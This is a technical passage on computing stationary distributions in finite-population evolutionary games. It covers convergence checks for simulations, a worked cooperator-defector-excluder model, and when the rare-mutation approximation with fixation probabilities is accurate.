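The divergence is zero only if P and Q are identical. The order of P and Q matters, because the divergence is infinite if P gives positive probability to a configuration to which Q gives none.

The program runs for $r_0$ steps, then in blocks of k steps. After each block, it calculates the divergence of the new estimate from the previous one, and it stops once the divergence is at most a tolerance ε. Hindersin and colleagues used $r_0=100Z$, $k=100{,}000Z$ and ε = 10⁻⁴. If the population spends half its time in each of two regions, this tolerance corresponds to a shift of about 0.7 percentage points from one region to the other.

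The rule was tested on three games, with each run starting from a single mutant. In the first game, one strategy is always better. The second is a coexistence game, and the third is a coordination game in which players earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For most values of β and μ, the simulated distribution was close to the exact one, but it was far from it for the coordination game with β = 10 and μ = 0.1.

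### When a run only looks converged

The coordination game is bistable, which means selection pushes the population towards whichever strategy is already in the majority. A run that starts with one A-player among B-players stays near full B. Every block then gives almost the same distribution, so the program stops before the population gets near full A.

For 50 individuals, the transition probabilities imply that the population takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ steps on average to cross from one side to the other. At five million steps per block, that is around 2,700 blocks. By symmetry, the exact distribution gives each side half the probability. If a run matches the exact distribution within its own side but never reaches the other, its divergence from the exact distribution is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, even though the divergence between its successive blocks is practically zero.

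Hindersin and colleagues suggest starting several runs near the unstable point between the two sides, or from random configurations, and averaging the results. Longer blocks would also help, but not for much larger populations or stronger selection.

Averaging works in that example because the game is symmetric. In other games it can give the wrong weights, since the share of runs that end on each side depends on where they start. Suppose two A-players earn 1.1 each, two B-players earn 1 each, and an A-player and a B-player earn nothing against each other. With 50 individuals, β = 1, pairwise comparison and very rare mutation, the population spends $e^{2.4}\approx 11$ times as long at full A as at full B. But the unstable point is at about 24 A-players, so only slightly more than half of all random starts lead to full A. In short runs, the two would therefore appear almost equally common.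 To estimate the weights, a simulation has to run long enough for the population to cross many times in both directions.

*Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games* (2014) shows a run that stays near one state for a long time and only occasionally moves to the other. Sampling many short runs after the same number of steps does not avoid this problem. According to *When the mean is not enough* (2015), coordination games with little mutation first approach an intermediate distribution, in which the whole population plays one strategy in most runs, but few populations have since switched to another. The distribution across runs can look stable long before it resembles the stationary one.

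Simulating a coexistence game can mislead in the same way if mutation is extremely rare. *Analysis of these models*, a chapter of an online textbook, follows 30 players in a Hawk-Dove game who copy anyone they see doing better and choose a strategy at random with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Starting from 28 hawks, the population reaches an even mix after about 390 steps and stays near it until roughly step 10⁷. The stationary distribution describes the population well only after about 10¹⁰ steps, and it puts most of its probability on all hawks. Chance eventually eliminates the doves, and a new one then takes 2 × 10¹⁰ steps on average to appear.

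There is no general rule for when a run is long enough, but some tests can show when it is too short. *Techniques to Understand Computer Simulations* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2009) recommends starting runs from very different configurations and comparing the results, or dividing the runs into two batches and checking whether they agree. In its example with 100 simulated walkers, batches of 100 runs gave a rough approximation of the exact distribution, and batches of 50,000 runs gave a close one.

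For the coordination game, one run from full A and one from full B would immediately reveal the problem. But in the Hawk-Dove game, runs from 28 hawks and from 2 hawks both go to the even mix and agree. Runs disagree only if one starts with no doves, so the starting points should always include the uniform configurations.

### Checks for any computation

Exact methods can also give wrong answers, usually because the program solves a slightly different model from the intended one. The following checks take little time, and each detects different mistakes.

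The probabilities of all possible outcomes from a configuration, including no change, must be non-negative and sum to one. If they do not, the program has probably missed a neighbouring configuration or counted it twice, as the StochDynamics class does with four strategies. The sums also show whether each configuration's outgoing probabilities are in a row or a column of the matrix. For the population of four, they are in columns, since each column sums to one while the first row sums to 1.0375. Many programs calculate the probability of no change by subtracting the others from one, which makes the sum correct automatically. In that case, it is more useful to check for negative values or calculate the probability of no change separately.

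Applying the matrix to the computed distribution must leave it unchanged, so this test can reveal a wrong eigenvector or a solver that stopped too early. However, the flat vector that results from swapping rows and columns also passes. Comparing inflow and outflow for a few configurations, using the transition probabilities themselves, is safer. With a flat distribution over the population of four, full defection would gain 0.0275 in probability per step and lose 0.02, so the distribution is not stationary. As with repeated multiplication, even a tiny imbalance can accompany a large error if the second eigenvalue is close to 1.

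At β = 0, each of the d strategies must have an average share of 1/d if mutation treats them all alike. In *Stationary Frequencies and Mixing Times for Neutral Drift Processes with Spatial Structure*, McAvoy, Adlam and colleagues prove more generally that the average shares are those of the mutation process alone, whatever the population's size, structure or update rule, as long as any individual's descendants could take over the whole population. They follow an individual's line of ancestors. Without payoff differences, strategies don't affect who reproduces, so the strategy at the end of the line depends only on the original strategy and the mutations along the line. The influence of the original strategy disappears as the number of births in the line grows. For example, if cooperators mutate to defection with probability 0.02 and defectors to cooperation with probability 0.01, a third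 of the population cooperates on average.

An average share that differs from 1/d suggests an error that treats strategies differently, such as a wrong index or a missing mutation. This check cannot detect a wrong mutation convention, because the average is 1/d whether a mutant's new strategy is drawn from all strategies or only from the others. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* uses the same value as a benchmark, counting a strategy as favoured by selection if its average share exceeds 1/d.

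The full neutral distribution differs depending on whether mutants always switch strategy, and the formula in the previous section makes it easy to compute. With 100 individuals, three strategies, μ = 0.01 and pairwise comparison with others, all configurations are equally likely if mutants always switch. If they can also draw their current strategy, each configuration in which everyone plays the same strategy is about 13 times as likely as an even mix.

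This test can detect small discrepancies in published work. For 100 individuals and two strategies, Black and colleagues report that the distribution is flat at a mutation rate of 1/101, but the transition rates in their paper give 1/102. At 1/101, those transition rates make each single-strategy population about 4% less likely than an even mix.

Changing the order of the strategies should only change the order of the results, and two strategies with identical payoffs should have equal shares. If not, the program probably mixes up indices when it numbers the configurations or looks up payoffs. Adding a copy of an existing strategy can change the average level of each behaviour even in a correct program, because it gives mutants another way to adopt the copied behaviour. With two identical cooperative strategies and one defecting strategy, cooperation averages two thirds at β = 0, compared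 with one half when there is one of each. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* finds that the averages in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also depend on which mutations are possible.

Testing a game with an obvious winner reveals whether the program has swapped the rows and columns of the payoff matrix, an error that reordering the strategies doesn't catch. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, the swap would give cooperators payoffs of 6 and 7 and defectors 4 and 5, so cooperation would win.

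As μ becomes very small, the result should approach that of the rare-mutation chain. For the population of four, the limiting share of cooperators is 1/9 ≈ 0.1111. The full calculation gives 0.1153 at μ = 0.001 and 0.1115 at μ = 0.0001, so the difference shrinks about tenfold when μ does. If it stops shrinking at still lower rates, the program is losing precision. If the results approach a different limit, the imitation probabilities or the fixation probabilities are wrong. The test is unsuitable for coexistence games, for which *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) puts the necessary mutation rate at the order of $Z^{-1/2}e^{-Z}$, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for 100 individuals.

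Finally, the exact result for a small population should agree with a simulation. The simulation should follow the verbal description of the model, one individual at a time, because reusing the transition probabilities from the exact calculation would repeat any mistakes in them. For the population of four, a million steps estimate the average share of cooperators with a standard error of at most 0.002. The correct share is 0.330. It would be 0.261 if mutants could draw their current strategy and 0.301 if individuals could not pick themselves as role models, so the simulation easily distinguishes all three.

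A second program can serve the same purpose. The package that accompanies *Stationary Stability for Evolutionary Dynamics in Finite Populations* usually gives approximate results for three or more strategies, so a small disagreement with it in those cases does not necessarily mean an error.

In a bistable game, a simulation may take too long to reach the stationary distribution, even with few individuals. A shorter test of the transition probabilities is to compare the simulated and exact distributions after a fixed number of steps. The exact distribution comes from applying the transition matrix that many times to the starting distribution. In a coordination game from *Analysis of these models*, 100 players start evenly divided and never choose at random. After 500 steps, the probability that everyone uses the better strategy is 6.66%. Ten thousand short simulations would estimate this with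 a standard error of 0.25 percentage points.

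## A worked case with three strategies

Liu and colleagues' model of cooperators, defectors and excluders has 100 individuals and 5,151 possible configurations, few enough to compute the stationary distribution exactly. If excluders act early, defectors displace cooperators, excluders displace defectors, and cooperators slowly displace excluders.

### The exclusion game

Groups of N = 5 individuals repeatedly play a public goods game with a multiplier of F = 3. In each round, cooperators and excluders contribute 1, and everyone still in the group shares the tripled pot. The game continues after each round with probability w = 0.9, so it lasts r = 10 rounds on average. An excluder pays σ = 0.1 per game to monitor the others. In round ς it expels every defector, at a cost of $c_E$ = 0.4 each, and the defectors get nothing from that round on.

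Let K be the number of contributors in the group and $n_D$ the number of defectors. If the group includes an excluder and ς ≤ r, the payoffs are

$$\pi_C=\frac{FK}{N}(\varsigma-1)+F(r-\varsigma+1)-r,\qquad \pi_D=\frac{FK}{N}(\varsigma-1),\qquad \pi_E=\pi_C-c_E n_D-\sigma.$$

Without an excluder, a defector earns FKr/N and a cooperator earns r less. For a group of four contributors and one defector, this gives:

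| Group | Cooperator | Defector | Excluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No excluder | 14 | 24 | – |
| One excluder, acting in round 2 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 18.9 |
| One excluder, acting in round 9 | 15.2 | 19.2 | 14.7 |

A cooperator always earns more than an excluder in the same group, because it avoids the costs of monitoring and expulsion, yet excluders can earn more on average. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, which presents the one-shot model that Liu and colleagues extend, describes this as a case of Simpson's paradox. In a population of 60 cooperators, 20 defectors and 20 excluders, with exclusion in round 2, the hypergeometric formula gives average payoffs of 17.3, 8.5 and 19.1 respectively. Excluders earn more here because their groups always include an excluder, while 40% of cooperators are in groups without one.

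### Six moves and their average

In an interior configuration, where all three strategies are present, a member of any strategy can switch to either of the other two, so there are six possible moves. On an edge of the triangle, where one strategy is absent, there are four, and at a corner there are two. With 60 cooperators, 20 defectors and 20 excluders, the pairwise comparison rule with β = 2 and μ = 0.01 gives these probabilities:

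| From | To cooperator | To defector | To excluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | – | 0.003 | 0.120 |
| Defector | 0.121 | – | 0.041 |
| Excluder | 0.004 | 0.001 | – |

With probability 0.71, nothing changes. Selection is strong because payoffs add up over ten rounds. When a defector compares itself with a cooperator, the payoff gap is 8.8, and the defector almost always copies the cooperator.

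The gradient of selection is the expected change in the configuration over one step. A move to strategy U adds one U-player and a move away removes one, so the component for U is

$$g_U=\sum_{V\neq U}\left(T_{V\to U}-T_{U\to V}\right).$$

In the example, the gradient is +0.003 for cooperators, −0.158 for defectors and +0.155 for excluders. The components sum to zero because the population size is constant, so two of them determine the third. Traulsen and colleagues derive an approximation to the master equation for large populations, in which these differences form the drift term. A separate term describes random fluctuations, which the gradient leaves out.

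The gradient is an average, so it can differ from the most likely direction of evolution, although Liu and colleagues describe it as that direction. In the example, it points almost exactly from defectors to excluders, but a direct switch from defector to excluder is only the third most likely move. The two most likely moves are from defector to cooperator and from cooperator to excluder. Their effects on the number of cooperators nearly cancel, so together they replace defectors with excluders.

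### Reading arrows and shading together

A triangular plot shows each configuration as a dot, with darker dots for higher stationary probabilities and arrows for the gradient. If $\mathbf v_C$, $\mathbf v_D$ and $\mathbf v_E$ are the positions of the three corners, the dot and its arrow are

$$\mathbf x=\frac{i_C\mathbf v_C+i_D\mathbf v_D+i_E\mathbf v_E}{Z},\qquad \mathbf a=g_C\mathbf v_C+g_D\mathbf v_D+g_E\mathbf v_E.$$

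A program that instead plots two of the components at right angles on an equilateral triangle will draw most arrows in the wrong direction.

The arrows show the expected next step, and the shading shows where the population spends its time. The edge between excluders and cooperators illustrates the difference. With 50 of each and no defectors, cooperators earn only 0.1 more than excluders, so their number is expected to rise by 0.022 per step. The probability that someone switches between the two strategies, in either direction, is 0.255. The arrow is therefore short, and most of the movement is random.

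The population also crosses this edge slowly. If we ignore chance and mutation, cooperators need about 4,400 steps to grow from 10% to 90% in a population of excluders. Defectors need about 440 steps to do the same among cooperators, as do early-acting excluders among defectors. Other things being equal, slower stretches of the cycle have darker shading because the population stays there longer.

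The arrows at the corners point away from them, even though the population may spend much of its time there. In a population of cooperators, for example, only mutation can change anything, so the arrow is tiny and points inwards. With μ = 0.001 and exclusion in round 2, Liu and colleagues find that the population spends most of its time close to the three corners.

*Stationary Stability for Evolutionary Dynamics in Finite Populations* proves that in sufficiently large populations, the peaks and troughs of the stationary distribution lie where the expected next configuration is almost the same as the present one. The converse is false. In one of its examples, one type is twice as fit as the other, and a type's chance of reproducing grows with the square of its numbers. In a population of 100, the expected change is zero when about 33 individuals are of the fitter type, but the distribution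 has no peak there. The balance is unstable because the fitter type tends to decline below that number and spread above it.

In small populations, the balance point may also fall between configurations. In the exclusion game with ς = 2, when there are 12 excluders, their number falls by 0.007 per step on average if all the others cooperate and rises by 0.008 if one of the others defects. The gradient for excluders would be zero with about half a defector, so no dot in the plot marks the balance point.

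### Early and late exclusion

With early exclusion and μ = 0.01, Liu and colleagues find that the population spends most of its time with many cooperators and a sizable number of excluders. In their simulations, the three strategies rise and fall in turn. A few excluders are enough to protect cooperation. Setting the payoffs of cooperators and defectors equal in their large-population equations gives the share of excluders below which defectors earn more: 4.5% for exclusion in round 1, 5.0% for round 2 and 18% for round 8. In the population of 100 with exclusion in round 2, a lone defector earns more than cooperators only if there are at most five excluders.

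As exclusion moves to later rounds, the average share of defectors rises. The share of cooperators first rises slightly and then falls, while the share of excluders does the opposite. Immediate exclusion therefore doesn't quite maximise the share of cooperators in the finite population, although it does in the infinite population without mutation.

If exclusion comes in round 9, defectors prevail. A lone excluder among 99 defectors earns −0.9, while the defectors average 0.2. Excluders earn more than defectors only when there are at least 69 excluders, so they almost never spread from a single mutant. If exclusion came in round 2 instead, a lone excluder would earn 15.9.

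The result for round 9 depends on the payoff formulas using a fixed game length of ten rounds, which leaves two rounds after the defectors have had eight profitable ones. If games end at random instead, some last much longer. With w = 0.9, the expected number of rounds from the ninth onwards is $0.9^8\times 10\approx 4.3$. A lone excluder among defectors would then earn about 5.5 and could spread even when exclusion comes in round 9.

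The cost of monitoring matters less. In further calculations with w = 0.8 and exclusion in round 2, Liu and colleagues raise this cost from 0.3 to 0.7. Average cooperation falls, but the population still spends most of its time in configurations where cooperation is widespread.

### Three treatments of the same game

Liu and colleagues also analyse the game with the rare-mutation chain and with equations for infinite populations. Some of these calculations use w = 0.8, which shortens the average game to five rounds. In the table, late exclusion means round 9 of ten or round 5 of five. The shares for the rare-mutation chain at β = 2 follow from the paper's formula for fixation probabilities.

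| Treatment | Early exclusion | Late exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution, β = 2, μ = 0.01 | mostly cooperators with some excluders | mostly defectors |
| Rare-mutation chain, β = 2 | 73% excluders, 13% cooperators, 13% defectors | practically all defectors |
| Rare-mutation chain, β → ∞ | one third each | all defectors |
| Infinite population, no mutation | oscillations | all defectors |
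| Infinite population, with mutation | oscillations at μ = 10⁻⁸, a stable mixture from 10⁻⁴ | – |

The two rows for the rare-mutation chain differ because β = 2 is far from the limit of strong selection for one of the three transitions. A lone defector almost always takes over a population of cooperators, and a lone excluder almost always takes over a population of defectors. But a lone cooperator among excluders earns only 0.1 more than they do, so its chance of taking over is $1-e^{-0.2}\approx 0.18$. The population therefore stays about 5.5 times as long at full exclusion as at either of the other corners. The shares get close to one third each only once β reaches about 50.

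At β = 2, excluders are the most common strategy in the chain, but cooperators are the most common in the full distribution at μ = 0.01. The chain assumes that at most two strategies are present at once, so a defector that appears in a population of cooperators meets no excluders and takes over. At μ = 0.01, mutation keeps adding excluders to a population of cooperators, and a few of them can stop the defector.

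For infinite populations without mutation, the equations have one equilibrium with all three strategies, and it is unstable. With ς = 2 and w = 0.9, it consists of 94.4% cooperators, 5.0% excluders and 0.6% defectors, or less than one defector in a population of 100. Liu and colleagues prove that a cycle along the edges of the triangle attracts nearby trajectories. They also report a closed loop inside the triangle that attracts trajectories. Both can attract trajectories only if another loop between them repels trajectories.

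Research on rock-paper-scissors shows how mutation changes such cycles. Mobilia (2009), in *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*, studies a game in which the winner gains 1 and the loser loses ε. If ε > 1 and there is no mutation, the population moves ever closer to the edges. With a mutation rate μ towards each other strategy, it settles into a regular cycle as long as

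$$0<\mu<\frac{\varepsilon-1}{18},$$

and converges to an even mixture above that rate. For ε = 1.225, the critical rate is 0.0125. Toupo (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, reports that stable cycles occur for every pattern of mutation considered, even arbitrarily close to zero mutation.

In the exclusion game, the infinite population settles down at μ = 0.01, but the simulated population of 100 keeps oscillating. One possible reason, based on Mobilia's analysis, is that random fluctuations in a finite population can sustain large, irregular cycles around a mixture that would be stable in an infinite one.

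The same value of μ also has different effects in the two models. In the infinite-population equation, the flow of mutants is proportional to payoff, which is about 10 for cooperators and excluders when w = 0.8. Selection between them depends on a payoff difference of 0.1. At μ = 0.01, mutation is about 20 times as strong relative to that selection as it is in the finite process.

### Average shares and group success

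The simplest summary of a stationary distribution is each strategy's average share,

$$\bar\rho_U=\frac1Z\sum_{\mathbf i} i_U\,p_{\mathbf i}.$$

Sometimes strategies are not the same as actions, as in the model from *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*. Groups of six form from a population of 60. Each player has an endowment of 1 and may contribute 0.1. If fewer than three contribute, everyone in the group loses what they have left with probability R, which varies uniformly between 0 and 1 from game to game. Some players always contribute and others never do. Adaptive agents pay a fee to learn R and contribute only if it is at least as high as their tolerance threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, they contribute in a fraction α = 0.8 of games, so average cooperation is

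$$P_C=\frac1Z\sum_{\mathbf i}\left(\alpha\, i_A+i_C\right)p_{\mathbf i},$$

where $i_A$ and $i_C$ are the numbers of adaptive agents and unconditional cooperators.

With a mutation rate of 1/60, cooperation falls as the threshold rises. Compared with a population without adaptive agents, the population cooperates more at low thresholds and less at high ones. Selection is only part of the reason. If everyone chose a strategy at random, average cooperation would be (1 + α)/3 with adaptive agents and 1/2 without them. The value with adaptive agents is 0.60 at a threshold of 0.2 and 0.40 at a threshold of 0.8, so they would raise cooperation at the lower threshold and reduce it at the higher one even if payoffs had no effect.

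Raising the fee makes adaptive agents rarer. This reduces cooperation when their threshold is low, since they would mostly have contributed, and increases it when the threshold is high.

Group success is the fraction of groups that reach the target. For one configuration, the model calculates

$$a_G(\mathbf i)=\sum_{j_A+j_C\le N}\frac{\binom{i_A}{j_A}\binom{i_C}{j_C}\binom{Z-i_A-i_C}{N-j_A-j_C}}{\binom{Z}{N}}\left[\alpha\,\theta(j_A+j_C-3)+(1-\alpha)\,\theta(j_C-3)\right],$$

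where $j_A$ and $j_C$ are the numbers of adaptive agents and unconditional cooperators in the group, and θ is 1 if its argument is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The bracket covers the games in which adaptive agents contribute and those in which they don't. The denominator counts groups drawn from the whole population, because no focal player has a reserved place. Average group success is then

$$\eta_G=\sum_{\mathbf i}p_{\mathbf i}\,a_G(\mathbf i).$$

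Averaging $a_G$ over the population's states can give a different result from computing it from the average strategy shares. With 30 unconditional cooperators and 30 defectors, 66% of groups succeed. A population that spends half its time at full cooperation and half at full defection has the same average shares, but only 50% of its groups succeed on average. Putting the average shares into the formula for $a_G$ would give 66% in both cases.

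The rate of group success also doesn't measure how often players lose their endowments. If all 60 players are adaptive agents with a threshold of 0.5, they contribute together or not at all, and half of their groups succeed. Groups fail only when R is below 0.5, so they lose their endowments in 12.5% of games. With 30 unconditional cooperators and 30 defectors, more groups succeed, but failures occur at every level of risk, and groups lose their endowments in 16.8% of games.

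*Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* (Pacheco and Santos, 2024) applies the same method to 40 rich and 160 poor countries, whose behaviour also changes the risk. A rich country contributes four times as much as a poor one, so a group of six can reach its target with one rich and one poor contributor, whereas it would need five poor contributors alone. The distribution peaks at about 33 rich and 127 poor cooperators, and average group success is 84%. The population spends only about 0.5% of the time in the most likely configuration, the darkest dot in the plot, so the shaded region is more informative than that single point.

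### Averages of mixtures that rarely occur

In the exclusion game with early exclusion, extremely rare mutation and very strong selection, each strategy has an average share of one third. This average lies at the centre of the triangle, but the population is almost always at a corner, where everyone uses the same strategy. The average therefore does not describe a typical population, and few groups contain both defectors and excluders.

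*Stationary Stability* makes the same point with two strategies. Each strategy has an average frequency of one half in a symmetric coexistence game, where the distribution peaks at an even split, and in a neutral population with very rare mutation, where it peaks at the two states in which everyone plays the same strategy.

An average can also stay constant while the distribution changes. *Entropic Equilibria Selection of Stationary Extrema in Finite Populations* studies a symmetric game with three strategies, 60 individuals and μ = 1/60. The distribution has local peaks or troughs at the centre of the triangle, the midpoints of the edges and the corners. The probabilities of these states change with selection intensity, but each strategy's average share remains one third by symmetry.

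A triangular plot reveals such differences immediately. If there is no room for a plot, or there are too many strategies to draw one, a paper can report how much of the time nearly everyone uses the same strategy:

$$\sum_{U}\ \sum_{\mathbf i:\ i_U\ge 0.9Z}p_{\mathbf i}.$$

This number is 1 in the exclusion game's rare-mutation limit and 0 for a population that always stays near an even three-way mixture.

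## Deciding whether the rare-mutation shortcut is accurate enough

The rare-mutation chain keeps only the d configurations in which everyone uses the same strategy. With 16 strategies and 100 individuals, it has 16 states, while the full chain has about 2 × 10¹⁸. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* uses the shortcut for a 16-strategy model because analysing every configuration is infeasible. The shortcut assumes that each invasion ends before the next mutant appears, so its accuracy depends on how long invasions last.

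### Fixation probabilities

Suppose a single V-player appears in a population of U-players and no further mutation occurs. Let $x_k$ be the probability that V eventually takes over when k individuals use it, with $x_0=0$ and $x_Z=1$. The next change raises or lowers k in the ratio of T⁺(k) to T⁻(k), so

$$x_{k+1}-x_k=\frac{T^-(k)}{T^+(k)}\,(x_k-x_{k-1}).$$

Each difference is a known multiple of the first one, $x_1$, and together they add up to one. The fixation probability is therefore

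$$\phi_{U\to V}=x_1=\left[1+\sum_{k=1}^{Z-1}\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{T^-(j)}{T^+(j)}\right]^{-1}.$$

Under the pairwise comparison rule, the ratio T⁻(j)/T⁺(j) is $e^{-\beta(f_V-f_U)}$, with payoffs taken at j V-players. The Moran process with exponential fitness has the same ratio and hence the same fixation probabilities. If V's payoff advantage Δ is constant, the sum simplifies to

$$\phi_{U\to V}=\frac{1-e^{-\beta\Delta}}{1-e^{-\beta\Delta Z}},$$

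and without payoff differences it is 1/Z.

In the population of four playing the donation game, a cooperator is twice as likely to copy a defector as a defector is to copy a cooperator. A lone cooperator's strategy takes over with probability 1/(1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 1/15, and a lone defector's with probability 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) = 8/15.

### From fixation probabilities to long-run shares

In a uniform population of U-players, a V-mutant appears with probability μ/(d − 1) per step. The probability of moving from all U to all V is therefore

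$$M_{U\to V}=\frac{\mu}{d-1}\,\phi_{U\to V}\qquad(V\neq U),$$

and the diagonal entries make each row sum to one. The stationary distribution of this d-by-d matrix gives the share of time in each uniform population. With two strategies, A's share is

$$s_A=\frac{\phi_{B\to A}}{\phi_{B\to A}+\phi_{A\to B}}.$$

For the population of four, cooperators get (1/15)/(9/15) = 1/9, or 0.111. The full chain gives 0.330 at μ = 0.1.

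Fudenberg and Imhof work through a Moran process with three strategies, in which fitness equals payoff:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 earns | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Strategy 2 earns | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Strategy 3 earns | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so every uniform population resists invasion. For ten individuals, the formula gives these fixation probabilities, all well below the neutral value of 0.1:

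| Residents | Mutant 1 | Mutant 2 | Mutant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | – | 0.0044 | 0.0052 |
| Strategy 2 | 0.0168 | – | 0.0463 |
| Strategy 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0033 | – |

With three strategies and equal mutation rates, the stationary shares have a simple form. The share of strategy 1 is proportional to

$$\phi_{2\to1}\phi_{3\to1}+\phi_{2\to1}\phi_{3\to2}+\phi_{3\to1}\phi_{2\to3},$$

where each product is one way for both other populations to lead to strategy 1, directly or through each other. The shares are 0.716, 0.061 and 0.223. For 50 individuals, they are 0.082, 0.000 and 0.918, so the most common strategy changes with population size.

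The mutation rate multiplies every off-diagonal entry of the transition matrix, so it cancels out of the stationary distribution. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* leaves it out and uses φ/(d − 1), while Lim (2020), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters*, multiplies the fixation probabilities by Zμ/d. Both methods give the same shares.

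The order of the indices matters. *Evolution of Coordination* defines its fixation probability with the resident first and the mutant second, but reverses that order in the formula for its matrix. Implementing both as written would give cooperators in the population of four a share of 8/9 instead of 1/9.

Any other long-run average can be computed from the same d shares. For example, *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies* calculates the fraction of cooperative acts in each uniform population and weights it by that population's share of time.

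### Why the shortcut works in the limit

Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem gives conditions under which the full stationary distribution approaches that of the d-by-d matrix as the mutation rate approaches zero. Without mutation, an absent strategy must stay absent and every mixed population must eventually become uniform. With mutation, the probability that a single mutant appears in a uniform population must be proportional to the mutation rate, and the probability that two or more appear at once must be negligible in comparison. The d-by-d matrix must also have only one stationary distribution.

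The proof uses a reduced chain that records the population only when everyone plays the same strategy. This chain can move to a different strategy only after a mutation. As the mutation rate μ falls, the chance of a second mutation before the first mutant's invasion ends goes to zero, so the mutant's probability of taking over approaches the fixation probability without mutation. The share of time the full chain spends in mixed populations also goes to zero, so the share of time spent at each strategy converges in the two chains. *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (2024) measures time in units of 1/μ for this limit, so the duration of an invasion of fixed length shrinks to zero as μ falls.

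For small μ, the fraction of time the population spends with exactly two strategies present is proportional to μ, and the fraction with three or more is even smaller. Payoffs when three strategies meet therefore do not affect the limit as μ → 0.

The relative rates of different mutations affect the limit. Fudenberg and Imhof recalculate their example with strategy 2 players mutating a hundred times less often than the others. Each period in which the whole population plays strategy 2 then lasts a hundred times as long on average, and in a population of ten, that state's share of the stationary distribution rises from 0.061 to 0.867.

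The theorem also covers populations on networks. The reduced chain still has one state per uniform population, but the probability of a takeover is averaged over the positions where the mutant might appear. For example, suppose an odd number of players on a ring each choose the best reply to their two neighbours in a coordination game. The risk-dominant strategy is the better choice for a player whose neighbours play different strategies. A single mutant playing it can start a takeover of a population that plays the other strategy, but a single mutant playing the other strategy cannot displace it. As mutations become rare, the stationary probability that everyone plays the risk-dominant strategy therefore approaches one.

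If there are two uniform populations that no single mutant can take over, the d-by-d matrix has more than one stationary distribution and the theorem does not apply. This cannot happen under the Fermi rule with finite β, because a mutant always has a positive probability of taking over. A computer may still round two tiny fixation probabilities to zero, but working with their logarithms avoids this.

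In games with distinct roles, such as buyer and seller, each role can have its own population. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* extends the theorem to this case. Two populations of 20 with four strategies each have about three million joint configurations, but only 16 in which both populations are uniform. The fixation probabilities are also simpler, because all sellers use the same strategy while a mutant spreads among the buyers. Each buyer strategy's payoff therefore stays constant, and a formula for constant fitness applies.

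Benaïm, Bravo and Faure (2026) consider mutation rates that decline over time. They prove that if the rate declines in a controlled way, the shares of time spent in each state converge to one particular stationary distribution of the limiting chain. How fast the rate may decline depends on an energy barrier of the limiting process.

### Measuring the error

Wu and colleagues measure the error of the shortcut by the total variation distance between the two stationary distributions, the same measure that defines the mixing time. For distributions p and q, it is

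$$d_{TV}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|.$$

The total variation distance between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of configurations. The error in a strategy's average share can never exceed this distance.

For the population of four at μ = 0.1, the distance is 0.547. This equals the probability that the population is mixed, because both uniform populations are less probable in the full chain than in the shortcut. The error in the average share of cooperators is smaller, 0.219, because some of the errors cancel. In a symmetric game, the average can be exactly right even when the distance is close to one.

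For two strategies under the Fermi rule, Wu and colleagues find that the answer depends on whether the game is a coexistence game:

- In all other games, a mutation rate below order 1/(Z ln Z) is sufficient for a small error.
- In a coexistence game, a mutation rate below order exp(−Z)/√Z is necessary for a small error.

The result extends to the Moran process and to other imitation rules in which the probability of copying rises smoothly with the payoff difference. It assumes that the population is large compared with β times the payoffs. The proof also approximates each stationary probability by its value at μ = 0 plus a term proportional to μ. This is possible because the probabilities are smooth functions of the mutation rate down to zero, as *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) shows for a broad class of models with two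 types. The approximation is accurate only when the term proportional to μ is small.

There is no corresponding theorem for more than two strategies, but Wu and colleagues speculate that 1/(Z ln Z) still applies if the game has no stable mixture of any subset of its strategies.

### How long invasions last

The expansion has a simple interpretation. If mutants appear with probability μ per step and each invasion lasts D steps on average, the population is mixed for a share of roughly μD of the time, as long as μD is small. For a V-mutant among U-players, the average duration is

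$$D_{UV}=\phi_{U\to V}\sum_{j=1}^{Z-1}\frac{1}{T^+(j)}\sum_{n=j}^{Z-1}\ \prod_{i=j+1}^{n}r_i,\qquad r_i=\frac{T^-(i)}{T^+(i)},$$

with transition probabilities at μ = 0 and a product without factors (n = j) equal to 1. This average includes invasions that fail. For any number of strategies, the probability of a mixed population is then approximately

$$\frac{\mu}{d-1}\sum_U s_U\sum_{V\neq U}D_{UV},$$

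where $s_U$ is the share of U in the rare-mutation chain. Nothing in this formula involves more than two strategies at a time, so it is cheap to compute even when the full chain is out of reach.

In the population of four, a cooperator's invasion lasts 10.9 steps on average and a defector's lasts 16.5. The average is 11.6 steps when these are weighted by 8/9 and 1/9, the shares of the all-defector and all-cooperator populations they invade. The population is therefore mixed for an estimated fraction 11.6μ of the time, which is 5% at a mutation rate μ of about 0.004. At μ = 0.1, the estimate is 1.16, so the shortcut does not apply because a probability cannot exceed 1.

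In larger populations, the average duration depends heavily on the game. The table uses Black and colleagues' coordination and coexistence games, with payoffs of 2 and 1. All figures are for a population of 100 under pairwise comparison, with role models drawn from the whole population.

| Game | β | Average invasion (steps) | μ for a mixed population 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 1 | 170 | 0.0003 |
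| No payoff differences | any | 1,035 | 0.00005 |
| Coexistence | 0.01 | 1,140 | 0.00004 |
| Coexistence | 1 | 4 × 10¹² | 10⁻¹⁴ |

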